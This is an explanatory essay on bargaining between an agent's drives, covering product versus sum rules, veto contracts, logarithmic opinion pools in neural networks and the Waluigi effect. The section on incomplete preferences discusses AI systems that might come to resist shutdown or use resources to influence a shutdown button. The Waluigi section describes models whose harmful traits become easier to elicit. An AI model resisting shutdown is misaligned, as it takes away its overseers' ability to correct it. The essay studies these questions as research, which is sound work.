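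The third option is for the agent to multiply the drives' utilities within each outcome and treat the product as its own utility, which was the milder rule for protecting drives after the draw. For Alice and Bob, California is then worth 0.20, Boston 0.16 and Atlanta 0.12, so Boston is a better fallback than Atlanta whatever the chance of California. No one can pump this agent for money, and it treats any outcome that gives either party zero as the worst possible. But the agent would rather give two drives 0.1 each for certain than toss a fair coin that gives one drive 1 and the other 0, even though the toss gives each an expected 0.5.

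An agent that averages the logarithms of the outcomes also satisfies independence, because the result is still the expected value of a single quantity. When a drive can reach exactly zero, that quantity can be minus infinity, so the agent instead violates the continuity axiom, which roughly requires that a sufficiently small chance of a terrible outcome not reverse a preference. This agent also rejects lotteries that every drive would prefer.

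Garrabrant asked one critic whether, and why, Bob could have preferences if the couple couldn't. The critic replied that it depends on what counts as a preference, then used Harsanyi's theorem to argue that only a weighted sum gives a group preferences like an individual's. The critic wrote that a group might have good practical reasons to use the product rule, but that the rule is then a mechanism for collective decisions and shouldn't be called a kind of rationality. This answer assumes that preferences must satisfy the axioms, which Garrabrant denies. Bob may also have conflicting drives, which would put him in much the same position as the couple.

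The theorem also doesn't supply the multipliers, so an agent that adds still has to put its drives' utilities on a common scale.

### Counting a missed job as part of the outcome

Another critic of the example thought the couple satisfies the axioms. Moving to Atlanta after Bob misses out on a job may be a different outcome from moving to Atlanta when there was never a job. If the couple's utility function can assign different values to these two outcomes, it can represent both of their choices.

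For example, let California be worth 1 and Boston 0.5. Let Atlanta be worth 0.4 if there was never a job and 0.6 if Bob missed out on one. In a direct choice, Boston is better than Atlanta because 0.5 is more than 0.4. But with an 80% chance of the job in California, Atlanta is the better fallback, giving an expected value of 0.92 compared with 0.90 for Boston. The critic found this a far more natural way to combine two people's preferences. He suspected that geometric rationality still appealed to people because human preferences are roughly logarithmic in most resources, but a single utility function can express such preferences.

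But the lost job doesn't explain everything the couple would do. If Bob's chance of getting it had been only 10%, the fallback under the product rule would have been Boston, by 0.164 to 0.157. The description of Atlanta would therefore have to include both that Bob didn't get the job and how likely he had been to get it. A utility function over such outcomes can fit the couple's choices, but it doesn't show the rule that produced them, and it needs a new entry for each new probability.

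Gustafsson discusses the same defense for someone with circular preferences, who might claim to prefer A to B, but to prefer B to "A when I could have had it more cheaply". If an agent may describe its outcomes as finely as it likes, any series of choices can satisfy the axioms.

### Paperclips and staples

On the mailing list SL4, the writer and computer engineer Wei Dai had described a similar conflict between two AIs. One wants to turn the universe into paperclips and the other into staples. Each has a utility of 1 if its product takes up at least 60% of the accessible universe, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both could fail, for instance by fighting a destructive war or settling for half each.

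They could instead merge into an AI that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities. Suppose the merged AI would have a 95% chance of success with paperclips and a 90% chance with staples. With equal weights, it would always make paperclips, even though the difference is small. If the staple AI knew these numbers before the merger, it would refuse. Both might accept a machine that tosses a fair coin to choose between the two, which gives the paperclip AI a 47.5% chance of success and the staple AI a 45% chance. But a machine that satisfies the standard axioms can't strictly prefer the toss to both plans. Dai concluded that two rational AIs might agree to merge only if the merged AI is irrational, and that decision theorists might need a broader definition of rationality.

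A commenter pointed out a simpler solution. The two AIs could hand over their resources, toss a coin they both trust, and then build a new AI that maximizes the winner's utility function. The new AI satisfies all the axioms because the toss happens before it exists.

Another commenter asked why the coin should be fair. The odds each AI would accept depend on how well it would do in a war, so a stronger AI could insist on a weighted coin. This is the question of the disagreement point again, and the toss doesn't settle it. In every version, though, the loser's goal has no influence after the toss, so the resulting machine doesn't weigh fairness between the parties, even though fairness shaped the merger.

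### A sum that matches today's choice

A veto could also disappear without a coin toss. Garrabrant argues that a utilitarian and an egalitarian can agree on Nash's solution. By the same reasoning, and under the same conditions, some weighted sum matches the product rule's choice.

He rescales each party's utility so that it equals 1 at the product rule's choice. As in the derivation of each drive's guaranteed share, a small step toward any other option can't raise the product rule's score. So no option has a weighted average of rescaled utilities above 1, and the weighted sum can pick the same option as the product.

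In the original units, the sum multiplies drive $i$'s utility by

$$\frac{w_i}{N_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the drive's weight and $N_i$ is its expected utility at the product rule's choice. The multiplier is larger for a drive that is getting little, and it changes when the options change. When the couple has an 80% chance of California, $N$ is 0.84 for Bob and 0.28 for Alice, so the matching sum counts Alice's utility three times as much as Bob's. With only the two cities and a lottery between them, it counts hers 1.5 times as much.

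Suppose the couple keeps the first sum. Before they hear about the job, Atlanta beats Boston as the fallback by 1.68 to 1.56. After the job falls through, Atlanta still wins, by 2.0 to 1.4. They no longer need to be updateless, because maximizing the sum gives them the same plan at every step. In general, if an agent's drives share the same beliefs and it chooses one policy for its whole life by the product rule, it will later act as if it were maximizing a single fixed sum, apart from ties.

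Keeping that sum is dangerous when circumstances change in an unanticipated way. In the earlier example, two drives with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 divide a day. The product rule gives them 0.9 and 0.1 of the day, so the matching multipliers are both 1. Every division then has the same total, so the sum allows the 90/10 split but doesn't favor it.

Now suppose the first drive becomes 1% more productive and gets a utility of $1.01t$ from a share $t$ of the day. The sum becomes

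$$1.01t + (1-t) = 1 + 0.01t$$

This is highest when $t = 1$, so the second drive gets no time. The product rule would still give it a tenth of the day. A 1% improvement in one drive's productivity has reduced the other drive's time to zero, because the agent kept the multipliers that were correct before the improvement.

The loss is more gradual if each drive's utility is the square root of its share. The 90/10 split is then the only one that maximizes the sum, and a 1% improvement in the first drive's productivity reduces the second drive's share from 10% to about 9.8%. If the first drive became twice as productive, the second drive's share would fall to 2.7%.

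A weak drive that gives up its veto is better off if it can anticipate how the options may change. Suppose the two drives had known before they bargained that there was a 50% chance of the first drive's productivity doubling. Applying the product rule to the whole policy would have given the second drive about 18.6% of the day if productivity stayed the same and 5.4% if it doubled. The second drive would still get less when the first was more productive, but it would get more of an ordinary day in return.

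### Contracting out of a veto

The alignment researcher John Wentworth once thought that drives with a veto needn't agree to give it up. He had argued that a committee whose members must all agree to any change is a natural model of an agent. Suppose one of two members wants pepperoni on a pizza and the other wants mushrooms. If the committee already has either topping, it won't swap it for the other, because one member would object. No one can charge it for a series of trades that ends where it began, so the usual money pump doesn't work on it, yet no single utility function over toppings describes it.

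Preferences of this kind are incomplete, because the committee neither prefers one topping nor counts the two as equally good. If it did count them as equally good, it would prefer a slightly better version of either one to the other. Wentworth thought financial markets work in much the same way, because each trader can refuse a trade.

Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that members with vetoes can usually gain by signing a contract that turns them into one utility maximizer. In their example, John and David share a pizza and have three chances to trade it for another. They accept a trade only if both prefer the new topping.

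Suppose they start with cheese, and each offer is equally likely to be any of the other four toppings. The last two columns of the table show the chances of ending up with each topping.

| Topping | David's utility | John's utility | With both vetoes | With the contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | 4/64 | 1/64 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | 9/64 | 9/64 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | 14/64 | 17/64 |
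| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 37/64 | 37/64 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they can't get there by way of anchovy because John refuses to trade mushroom for anchovy and David refuses to trade anchovy for pepperoni. So they agree in advance that John will give up his veto for certain and that David will give up his with a probability of 2/3. As soon as they sign, they make a single random draw to decide whether David gives up his veto.

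Only a probability of 2/3 leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged. At that probability, the contract's sole effect is to turn a 3/64 chance of mushroom into a 3/64 chance of pepperoni. Both members of the pair gain 3/64 of a unit of utility, with no added risk of a worse result for either. After the draw, a single utility function describes what the pair will do. It ranks pepperoni above anchovy if David gave up his veto. Otherwise it ranks them equally, and the pair keeps whichever it has.

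Wentworth and Lorell argue that something similar works whenever preferences have this kind of gap, where one option is unranked against two others that are ranked against each other. The members keep finding improvements until no such gap is left, and the system then acts as a utility maximizer. Which utility function it maximizes depends on how the members bargain. The process could stop early if the bargaining broke down.

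This is a bigger problem for vetoes over individual steps than for the product rule itself. John and David each measure a trade against the pizza they have, so their zero point moves whenever they accept one. If they applied the product rule once, to all the contracts available at the start, it would favor signing, because both expect to gain and neither gives up anything the rule protects. But they wouldn't apply it again after signing, so John could no longer refuse an anchovy pizza.

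The post acknowledges that John and David look ahead when they sign the contract, but then accept or refuse each trade as if it were the last. This makes sense if a designer or an optimizing process sets their preferences beforehand, but it is odd for people who can plan. If they did look ahead while trading, they would sometimes accept a worse pizza, hoping to exchange it for a better one, and the value of each topping would change over time. They might also disagree about which offers to expect, and then there may be no single probability that suits them both. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might solve this last problem.

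### Keeping the gaps by planning ahead

The argument matters for AI safety because the philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed training AI systems to have incomplete preferences, so that they are useful but don't resist being shut down. If such systems would gain by filling the gaps in their preferences, they might come to resist shutdown after all.

Thornley replied in a comment that *Why Not Subagents?* considers only one decision rule, which he calls a myopic veto rule. An agent following it turns down a trade if any of its utility functions ranks the new option below the current one. He agreed that this rule makes agents miss improvements, but other rules may not.

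Petersen developed a rule under which an agent considers all the plans still available and excludes any that leads to something worse than another plan would. The agent also remembers which plans it passed up and never settles for something worse than one of them. Otherwise it may choose freely. If a single agent had John and David's preferences and followed this rule, it could start with mushroom, accept anchovy, and finish with pepperoni. If it started with pepperoni, it might accept anchovy, but it would never go on to mushroom. Petersen proved that agents following the rule never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, even under uncertainty, though their preferences remain incomplete.

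He also asked whether a long series of choices would gradually fill the gaps, a process he calls trammelling. Trammelling doesn't occur if the agent discovers new branches of its decision tree that contain no new outcomes. If new outcomes appear, some of the agent's choices may become forced. But if the outcomes fall into separate classes, and the agent can compare any two outcomes within a class but none across classes, it can always choose freely among at least as many outcomes as there are classes.

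Wentworth wasn't persuaded. He argued in the comments that once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves as if its preferences were complete, so the rule just moves all the trammelling to the start. Petersen replied that picking an option doesn't show that the agent prefers it. An agent that chose B over A today might choose A if it faced the same choice again, and an observer who assumed it preferred B would predict its behavior wrongly. Wentworth answered that what matters for shutdown is whether the agent would use resources to influence the button. Another commenter thought that an agent could notice that its preferences divide into parts and trade them against each other, even if it had never contained separate subagents.

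The exchange ended without agreement, but Petersen's result does little to protect a weak drive in any case. His rule excludes only plans that are worse than some other plan by the agent's own preferences. In the earlier choice between A, B and C, A gave the strong drive 1 and the weak drive nothing, while B gave them 0.5 and 0.001. Neither is better for both drives, so an agent that prefers an option only when both drives do could pick A and leave the weak drive with nothing. Its preferences would be incomplete, and it would still be coherent by Petersen's standard. Incomplete preferences don't give the weak drive a veto, because they leave the agent free to choose either option and a veto would have to rule out A.

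### Choosing a leader by lot

An agent's drives could stop bargaining by choosing one of themselves at random to take over, as the paperclip and staple AIs did. A commenter raised this possibility as an objection to Richard Ngo's idea of coalitional agency, in which an agent's parts keep bargaining with each other. The commenter thought such a coalition was unstable because it might turn itself into an ordinary utility maximizer in this way.

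Ngo replied that choosing a leader at random is very far from the best the members could do for each other. He admitted that coalitions can collapse, as democracies sometimes fall into dictatorship, but he thought dictatorships are also unstable because other countries tend to overtake them. Another commenter countered that democracies have been dominant only since the 18th century and may not survive AI that can do most human work.

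How much the drives lose by choosing a leader at random depends on their utility functions. Suppose two drives with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 divide a day. If they value every hour equally, a lottery for the whole day with those odds gives them expected utilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the same as a 90/10 split. If their utility is the square root of their share, the lottery still gives them 0.9 and 0.1, but the split gives them about 0.95 and 0.32. Both drives would then refuse the lottery, since accepting it would reduce the strong drive's utility slightly and the weak drive's by more than two thirds.

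Ngo's reply is therefore good whenever the drives can share. But it doesn't show that they would keep bargaining, because a weighted sum with the right multipliers also produces the 90/10 split, without a leader or a lottery. The weak drive would lose nothing at first by agreeing to the sum, but its share would fall to 2.7% if the strong drive later became twice as productive and the agent kept the old multipliers.

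## How parts of a neural network multiply their outputs

Many trained neural networks multiply their parts' outputs. A language model, for example, writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities. If two parts of the network each add something to the scores, the network in effect multiplies the probabilities that each part would have given by itself. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) builds a theory of subagents on this fact.

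### Why adding scores multiplies probabilities

Researchers call these scores logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising the number $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

$$P(o) = \frac{e^{z(o)}}{\sum_{o'} e^{z(o')}}$$

Here $z(o)$ is the logit of outcome $o$. Suppose it is the sum of $a(o)$ from one part of the network and $b(o)$ from another. Because $e^{a+b} = e^a \times e^b$,

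$$P(o) \;\propto\; e^{a(o)} \times e^{b(o)} \;\propto\; P_a(o) \times P_b(o)$$

Here $\propto$ means "is proportional to", and $P_a$ and $P_b$ are the distributions that softmax would produce from each part's logits alone. The network's distribution is their product, rescaled to sum to one.

Suppose a model is finishing the sentence "Tonight I will ..." and has only three options. One part adds 2 to the logit for writing, −2 for calling a friend and 1 for walking. Another part adds −2, 2 and 1 to the same three logits.

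| | Write | Call a friend | Walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First part alone | 72.1% | 1.3% | 26.5% |
| Second part alone | 1.3% | 72.1% | 26.5% |
| Average of the two | 36.7% | 36.7% | 26.5% |
| Logits added | 10.7% | 10.7% | 78.7% |

Walking is each part's second choice, but it becomes the most likely outcome because neither part gives it a low score. If the model averaged the probabilities instead, walking would be the least likely.

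In a logarithmic pool, each member's distribution also has a weight, and the weights sum to one:

$$P(o) \;\propto\; P_1(o)^{w_1} \times P_2(o)^{w_2} \times \dots \times P_n(o)^{w_n}$$

In the table, both distributions have an exponent of 1, so the exponents sum to 2. We can still write the result as a pool with weights of one half if we double each part's logits first, since $a + b = \tfrac12(2a) + \tfrac12(2b)$. Doubling a part's logits makes its distribution sharper, giving more of the probability to its most likely outcome. Every sum of logits is therefore a logarithmic pool, but the sum doesn't determine how much of a part's influence comes from its weight and how much from its sharpness.

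Like the product rule, the pool gives a veto to every member with a positive weight. If one of them gives an outcome a probability of zero, the pool does too. A linear pool, which averages the probabilities, has no veto, because one member's zero only lowers the average. But softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero when the logits are finite, so the parts of a network can make an outcome very unlikely but can't rule it out.

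One forecaster's low probability can still have a large effect on a logarithmic pool. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), one forecaster gives an event a 0.1% chance and another gives it 50%. With equal weights, their logarithmic pool gives it about 3%, while a linear pool would give it 25%. In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a monster is under one of three beds. The logarithmic pool gives Bed 3 a 94.6% chance, while the linear pool gives it 49.98%. These numbers would result if two forecasters each nearly ruled out a different one of the first two beds, giving it 0.04%, and split the rest evenly between the other two beds.

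### What each pool gives up

Statisticians first studied these pools as ways to combine expert opinions. Lee and colleagues trace the "opinion pool" to a 1961 paper by M. Stone, and *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) credits the logarithmic version to Peter Hammond.

Each pool is the best compromise by some measure. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly one distribution predicts outcomes drawn from another:

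$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P_i) = \sum_o P(o) \ln \frac{P(o)}{P_i(o)}$$

The logarithmic pool is the distribution $P$ with the smallest weighted sum of these divergences. The sum would be infinite if $P$ allowed an outcome that some member ruled out, so each member has a veto. Swapping $P$ and $P_i$ in the formula gives the linear pool instead. The sum is then infinite if $P$ rules out an outcome that some member allows, so no member can veto an outcome that another allows.

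The pools also respond differently to evidence. Bayes' rule multiplies each outcome's probability by a likelihood $L(o)$, which says how strongly the evidence supports that outcome, and then rescales. If all members of a logarithmic pool update on the same likelihood, it comes out of the product unchanged because the weights sum to one:

$$\prod_i \big(P_i(o)\,L(o)\big)^{w_i} = L(o) \prod_i P_i(o)^{w_i}$$

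Updating the members and then pooling them therefore gives the same result as pooling first and then updating, a property statisticians call external Bayesianity. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) reports a proof about rules that compute an outcome's pooled probability, before rescaling, from the outcome and the members' probabilities for it. Among these rules, only logarithmic pools with weights summing to one have the property. The Kelly bettors formed a linear pool, and their shares had to change after every flip to match Bayes' rule. A logarithmic pool can keep its weights fixed, so a member doesn't lose weight by predicting badly.

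In exchange, the logarithmic pool gives different answers depending on how finely one divides the outcomes. Suppose two members have these distributions over three outcomes:

| | First outcome | Second outcome | Third outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.7 | 0.299 | 0.001 |
| Member 2 | 0.7 | 0.001 | 0.299 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.953 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Linear pool | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

If we merge the second and third outcomes into one called "anything else", both members give it a probability of 0.3. Their logarithmic pool also gives it 0.3 if we merge before pooling, but only 0.047 if we pool first. The linear pool gives 0.3 either way. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), no pooling formula can both be externally Bayesian and always avoid this inconsistency. Some statisticians have replied that a group's distribution needn't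 behave like one person's.

### Products of experts

In *Products of Experts* (1999), the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton proposed building a model by multiplying the probability distributions of several simple models, called experts, each of which enforces one constraint. Data that satisfy one expert's constraint but violate another's are unlikely under the product, because the second expert gives them a low probability. In a model of sentences, one expert might check that tenses agree, while another checks that nouns and verbs agree in number.

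Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, points out that multiplying the experts' probability distributions can give a sharper distribution than any single expert's, which averaging them can't do. Each expert can assign much of its probability to unsuitable data, as long as different experts assign it to different unsuitable data.

He also describes a slow way to draw samples from a product. Each expert samples an outcome independently, and the process repeats until all the samples match. In the "Tonight I will ..." example, both parts would pick walking in about 7% of rounds, writing in 1% and calling a friend in 1%. Walking therefore makes up 79% of the matching rounds, as in the table.

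Hinton's experts are parts of a model fitted to data and have no interests, so multiplying their distributions only resembles decision by unanimous consent. A product of distributions describes drives only if we also specify the goal each distribution represents.

### Distributions as agents

Lee and colleagues represent an agent by a probability distribution over outcomes. They draw on active inference, a theory in which agents predict the outcomes they favor and act to bring them about. An agent that likes cats, for instance, would give a high probability to seeing itself pet one. The agent's welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. They chose log-probability because language models are trained mainly on a measure of it.

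The paper combines agents by adding their weighted welfares and applying softmax to the total, which gives the logarithmic pool. It notes that a weighted sum of utilities is the standard method in economics, citing Harsanyi. A network's parts multiply their probabilities, which is the same as adding their log-probabilities, so whether the network adds or multiplies depends on which we count as utility.

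If logits are the utilities, the network has the same weakness as the sum rule. Multiplying all of a part's logits by ten makes that part far more influential, just as bigger numbers helped the Cookie Monster. Adding 5 to all of them, however, changes nothing, because softmax divides by the total.

Lee and colleagues say that a member benefits from joining a pool $P$ if its expected welfare is higher under $P$ than under its own distribution $P_i$. The difference is the welfare gap:

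$$\Delta_i = E_P[\ln P_i] - E_{P_i}[\ln P_i] = H(P_i) - H(P) - \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P_i)$$

$H$ is entropy, the average of $-\ln P(o)$, which is higher when a distribution is more spread out. A member gains if the entropy of its own distribution exceeds the pool's by more than the divergence. A pool is strictly unanimous if every member's gap is positive.

The two members with 0.7 on the first outcome form such a pool. For each of them,

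$$\Delta_i = 0.6176 - 0.2225 - 0.3085 = 0.0866$$

so each gains about 0.087 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Each nearly vetoes the other's second choice, and the freed probability goes mostly to the favorite they share.

It is less clear that both members are better off. For member 1, the probability of its second choice falls from 29.9% to 2.4%, and the probability of its worst outcome rises from 0.1% to 2.4%. This counts as a gain because the probability of its favorite rises from 70% to 95%. If the worst outcome were a catastrophe that the member's distribution was supposed to guard against, pooling would have made it 24 times as likely.

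The measure rises when probability concentrates on a member's favorite outcome, even if there are no other members. Suppose a lone agent gives two outcomes 70% and 30%. If it squares these probabilities and rescales them, the probability of its favorite rises to 84.5%, and its welfare, measured by its original distribution, rises by 0.12 nats. Lee and colleagues also prove that no agent can gain from a pool that makes every outcome equally likely.

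The gain also depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. If we merge the second and third outcomes, both members have the same distribution, so their pool has it too and neither gains anything.

### When every member can gain

With only two outcomes, Lee and colleagues prove that two members with different distributions can never form a strictly unanimous pool. Let member $i$ give the first outcome a probability of $x_i$, and let the pool give it $x$. The welfare gap becomes

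$$\Delta_i = (x - x_i) \ln \frac{x_i}{1 - x_i}$$

The pooled probability lies between $x_1$ and $x_2$. If both members favor the same outcome, the less confident one gains and the more confident one loses. If they favor different outcomes, both lose. For example, if the members give the first outcome 60% and 90%, their equal-weight pool gives it about 79%. The first member gains 0.075 nats and the second loses 0.25.

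What this theorem implies about a network depends partly on how we choose to weight its parts. Suppose one part's logits alone would give an outcome a probability of 70%, and another's would give it 75%. Adding the logits gives 87.5%, so both parts gain by their own distributions. To write the sum as a pool with weights of one half, we have to double each part's logits first, which turns the two probabilities into 84.5% and 90%. The second part now loses, even though the network and its output are the same in both descriptions.

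Linear pools are never strictly unanimous, however many outcomes there are. The weighted average of the welfare gaps is

$$\sum_i w_i \Delta_i = \Big(\sum_i w_i H(P_i) - H(P)\Big) - \sum_i w_i\, \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P_i)$$

When the members differ, the entropy of their average is higher than the average of their entropies, so the term in parentheses is negative. The divergences can't be negative, so the whole average is below zero and at least one member must lose. In the three-outcome example, each member would lose about 0.85 nats under a linear pool.

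Lee and colleagues prove that with three or more outcomes, a logarithmic pool can benefit every member, for any number of members and any weights below one. In their construction, every member is almost certain of the same default outcome. Each also gives a small probability to a private alternative, which the others consider far less likely. Pooling nearly eliminates the private alternatives, which makes the default even more likely.

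In that construction, the members agree on the favorite. A true compromise is possible, but the members must oppose the alternatives more strongly. Suppose there are five outcomes, and each member gives 40% to its own favorite, 38% to a second choice they share, 22% to a third choice of its own, and one in a million to each of the other member's first and third choices. Their equal-weight pool gives the shared second choice 99.4%, and each member gains about 0.06 nats. Both would lose if the one in a million were one in a thousand. This example is the strongest case for viewing a pool as a bargain, since each member gives up its favorite for an outcome it rates nearly as high.

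Lee and colleagues consider members that each give almost all their probability to a different outcome. Such members can't all gain from pooling, whatever their weights. Suppose each of three members gives 98% to its own outcome and 1% to each of the others. A member gains only if the pool gives its outcome more than 98%, and the pool can't do this for two outcomes at once. This argument covers all positive weights, whereas the proof in the paper's appendix assumes that the weights stay above some minimum. Drives that each strongly favor a different outcome therefore can't all gain from this kind of pooling, even though they are the most likely to need a bargain.

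### Copying or dividing a member

As with the product rule, copying a member doesn't change the pool if the copies split its original weight. Each copy also has the same welfare gap as the original. If a member is itself a pool of smaller parts, replacing it with those parts also leaves the overall distribution unchanged.

However, Lee and colleagues prove that a member can gain from a pool while one of its parts loses. Member 1 from the three-outcome example can be split into two parts of equal weight. One assigns the three outcomes probabilities of about 0.023, 0.974 and 0.003, and the other about 0.996, 0.004 and 0.00001. Pooling these parts reproduces member 1 exactly. Although member 1 gains 0.087 nats from joining member 2, the first part loses about 3.6 nats and the second about 0.4. In the same way, a drive that includes a concern for people could gain from a pool while that concern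 loses.

Lee and colleagues prove that a group can't be strictly unanimous either if all its members are small variations on the pool's own distribution, apart from special cases. The members' welfare gaps average to zero in a first-order approximation, so any member's gain comes with another's loss unless every first-order gap is zero. If a distribution does have a strictly unanimous set of members, so does every distribution close enough to it.

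A harder problem is that the same distribution can be split into members in endlessly many ways. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution without zeros is a logarithmic pool of any number of different members, with almost any weights. One can even choose some members in advance and then find others that make the pool equal the distribution. Suppose a model is equally likely to help or harm someone. Its distribution is the equal-weight pool of a member that helps 90% of the time and another that harms 90% of the time. It is also the pool of two indifferent members. So anyone can find a concern for people in any model by adding another member that cancels it out.

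We can infer almost nothing about which drives a network contains, or whether it contains any, from the fact that its output has the form of a pool. Evidence would have to come from inside the network or from how its behavior changes across situations. Lee and colleagues provide neither, since their paper consists of proofs and reports no experiments. They say their results don't require the members to be recognizable as particular circuits or personas in a trained model.

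### Luigi and Waluigi

The paper's best-known application is to the Waluigi effect: after developers train a language model to have a good trait, such as helpfulness, users may find it easier to bring out the opposite trait. The effect is named after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's games. Lee and colleagues treat "Luigi" as a helpful member of a pool and "Waluigi" as a member that pushes toward the opposite behavior.

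They describe each member by its log-profile, which shows how much more or less likely it makes each outcome, compared with its average under the pool:

$$v_i(o) = \ln P_i(o) - E_P[\ln P_i]$$

Two members are aligned if the average of $v_i v_j$ under the pool is zero or more, and anti-aligned if it is negative. When the weights change by small amounts $\Delta w_i$ that sum to zero, the pool changes from $P$ to $P'$, and

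$$\ln \frac{P'(o)}{P(o)} \approx \sum_i \Delta w_i\, v_i(o)$$

Now suppose Luigi's weight rises by $\delta$, but the pool may change only slightly. Luigi's extra weight pushes the pool toward Luigi, so something else has to push it back. Either anti-aligned members gain weight or other aligned members lose it. The theorem makes this precise. If Waluigi is the only anti-aligned member and no aligned member loses weight, then Waluigi's weight must rise by at least

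$$\frac{\delta\, \|v_H\|^2 - (\varepsilon + \|r\|)\, \|v_H\|}{|\langle v_W, v_H \rangle|}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed in the pool, $r$ is the error of the approximation, and $v_H$ and $v_W$ are the profiles of Luigi and Waluigi. Double bars denote a profile's size, and angle brackets denote the average product that defines alignment.

In this special case, the conditions under which the formula requires Waluigi's weight to rise can't all be met. The weight changes have to sum to zero, so if Luigi's weight rises and no aligned member's falls, Waluigi's must fall. The general claim still holds, because the added weight can come from a roughly neutral member. Suppose Luigi helps 80% of the time, Waluigi harms 80% of the time, and a neutral member does each half the time. Their weights are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. If Luigi's weight rises to 0.3 and the pool has to stay at 50/50,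 Waluigi's must also rise to 0.3, while the neutral member's falls to 0.4.

The result depends heavily on the requirement that the pool barely change. Lee and colleagues justify it by noting that developers often penalize a model for moving far from its original distribution during fine-tuning. But training for helpfulness is usually meant to change what the model does. If the pool in the example could move toward helping, Luigi could gain weight without Waluigi gaining any. The example also leaves the model's behavior unchanged, so explaining why harmful behavior becomes easier to bring out would also require an account of how a prompt shifts the weights.

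A second theorem supports bringing out Waluigi deliberately and then suppressing it. The theorem assumes that training can change the model only along directions its members' log-profiles already provide. Bringing out Waluigi adds a new direction, which can allow the same small change to reduce a harmful outcome further. Suppose the outcome has a probability of 10%, and the size of the allowed change is 0.1. If the existing directions capture half of what distinguishes the harmful outcome from the rest, the probability can fall to 8.5% at best, to first order. If adding Waluigi lets the directions capture all of it, the probability can fall to 7%.

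The comparison leaves out the downsides of bringing out Waluigi and the risk that suppression fails. It also rests on an assumption about which directions training can reach, and no one has yet shown that this assumption holds for real fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues call the Waluigi analysis a theoretical baseline, which seems right because no one has located the theorem's members in a network.

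### What a weak member gets

When lotteries are available, the product rule guarantees each drive a share of its best possible utility at least equal to its weight. A logarithmic pool doesn't guarantee this. Suppose two members have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and each assigns 99% probability to a different one of two outcomes. The pool gives the lower-weight member's favorite a probability of only 2.5%. If both members instead assign 99.9% to their favorites, that probability falls to 0.4%.

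The linear pool gives that outcome 10.8% in the first case and 10.1% in the second. Lee and colleagues compare linear pooling to a random dictatorship, the kind of draw the product rule selected in the earlier choice between options A and C. So when drives favor incompatible outcomes, the linear pool, which has no veto, can be closer to the Nash bargain than a pool that has one.

The logarithmic pool's advantage is that a member can make an outcome less likely, but how much less depends on the member's weight. If a member with weight 0.1 gives an outcome a probability of 0.001, its factor in the product is $0.001^{0.1}$, or about one half. Lee and colleagues describe a "veto effect" that lets any member block an outcome completely, but their main results assume that no member gives any outcome a probability of zero.

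### Single words and whole plans

Bargainers also compare whole plans, as Alice and Bob did when they chose a fallback city, while a language model applies softmax to one token at a time. Lee and colleagues likewise analyze a model's choice at a single step. Hinton noted that when a product of experts models a series of events, each expert's distribution is over whole sequences. Multiplying these distributions can give very different results from multiplying distributions over one token at a time.

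Suppose a model plans an evening by pooling the distributions of two equally weighted parts. Both parts give dinner 60% and a film 40%. For dinner, one part gives Italian food 99% and Thai food 1%, and the other does the reverse. For a film, they agree completely on which one. If the model pools the distributions one step at a time, it picks dinner 60% of the time, because the conflict over food has no effect until the next step. Pooling the distributions over whole evenings would give the film 77%, because each part nearly vetoes the other's dinner.

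A trained model might still avoid the conflict, since the logits for its first word can reflect what usually follows. But it would have to learn to do this, because multiplying the probabilities of the next word doesn't account for later words.

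## What training objectives add and what they multiply

A network that multiplies probabilities one token at a time may or may not multiply when it weighs whole plans or goals, depending on its training. Researchers train a network by adjusting its parameters to improve a score, called the training objective, that averages the network's results over many examples. Some objectives use an arithmetic mean and others use a geometric mean.

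### The argument from evolution

Garrabrant conjectured that evolution has inclined people toward geometric rationality. Over enough bets, Kelly bettors almost certainly end up with all the money, so natural selection might favor creatures that behave like them. As evidence, he noted that people tend to avoid risk and to match probabilities. If 80% of the cards in a deck are red, people often guess red about 80% of the time. This makes them right 68% of the time, but they could be right 80% of the time by always guessing red. Garrabrant thought the case was far from sound, and wrote that the question was best settled with data, which he hadn't studied in depth.

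Zhang, Brennan and Lo (2014), in *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk*, show when selection would produce probability matching. In their example, each animal picks one of two actions. One action gives it three offspring in sunshine and none in rain, and the other does the reverse. The chance of sunshine is 80%, and offspring behave as their parents did. If all the animals face the same weather, a lineage that always bets on sunshine dies out in the first rainy generation. If a fraction $f$ of the lineage bets on sunshine, the logarithm of its size grows each generation by an average of

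$$0.8 \ln(3f) + 0.2 \ln\big(3(1-f)\big)$$

This is highest at $f = 0.8$, by the same calculation we used to divide the day between two drives. The lineage then typically grows by a factor of about 1.8 per generation.

The answer changes if each animal has its own weather. In a large lineage, about 80% of the animals get sunshine each generation, so a lineage that always bets on sunshine grows by a factor of 2.4, while one that matches probabilities grows by only 2.04. Selection therefore favors matching when growth compounds *and* the whole lineage has the same luck.

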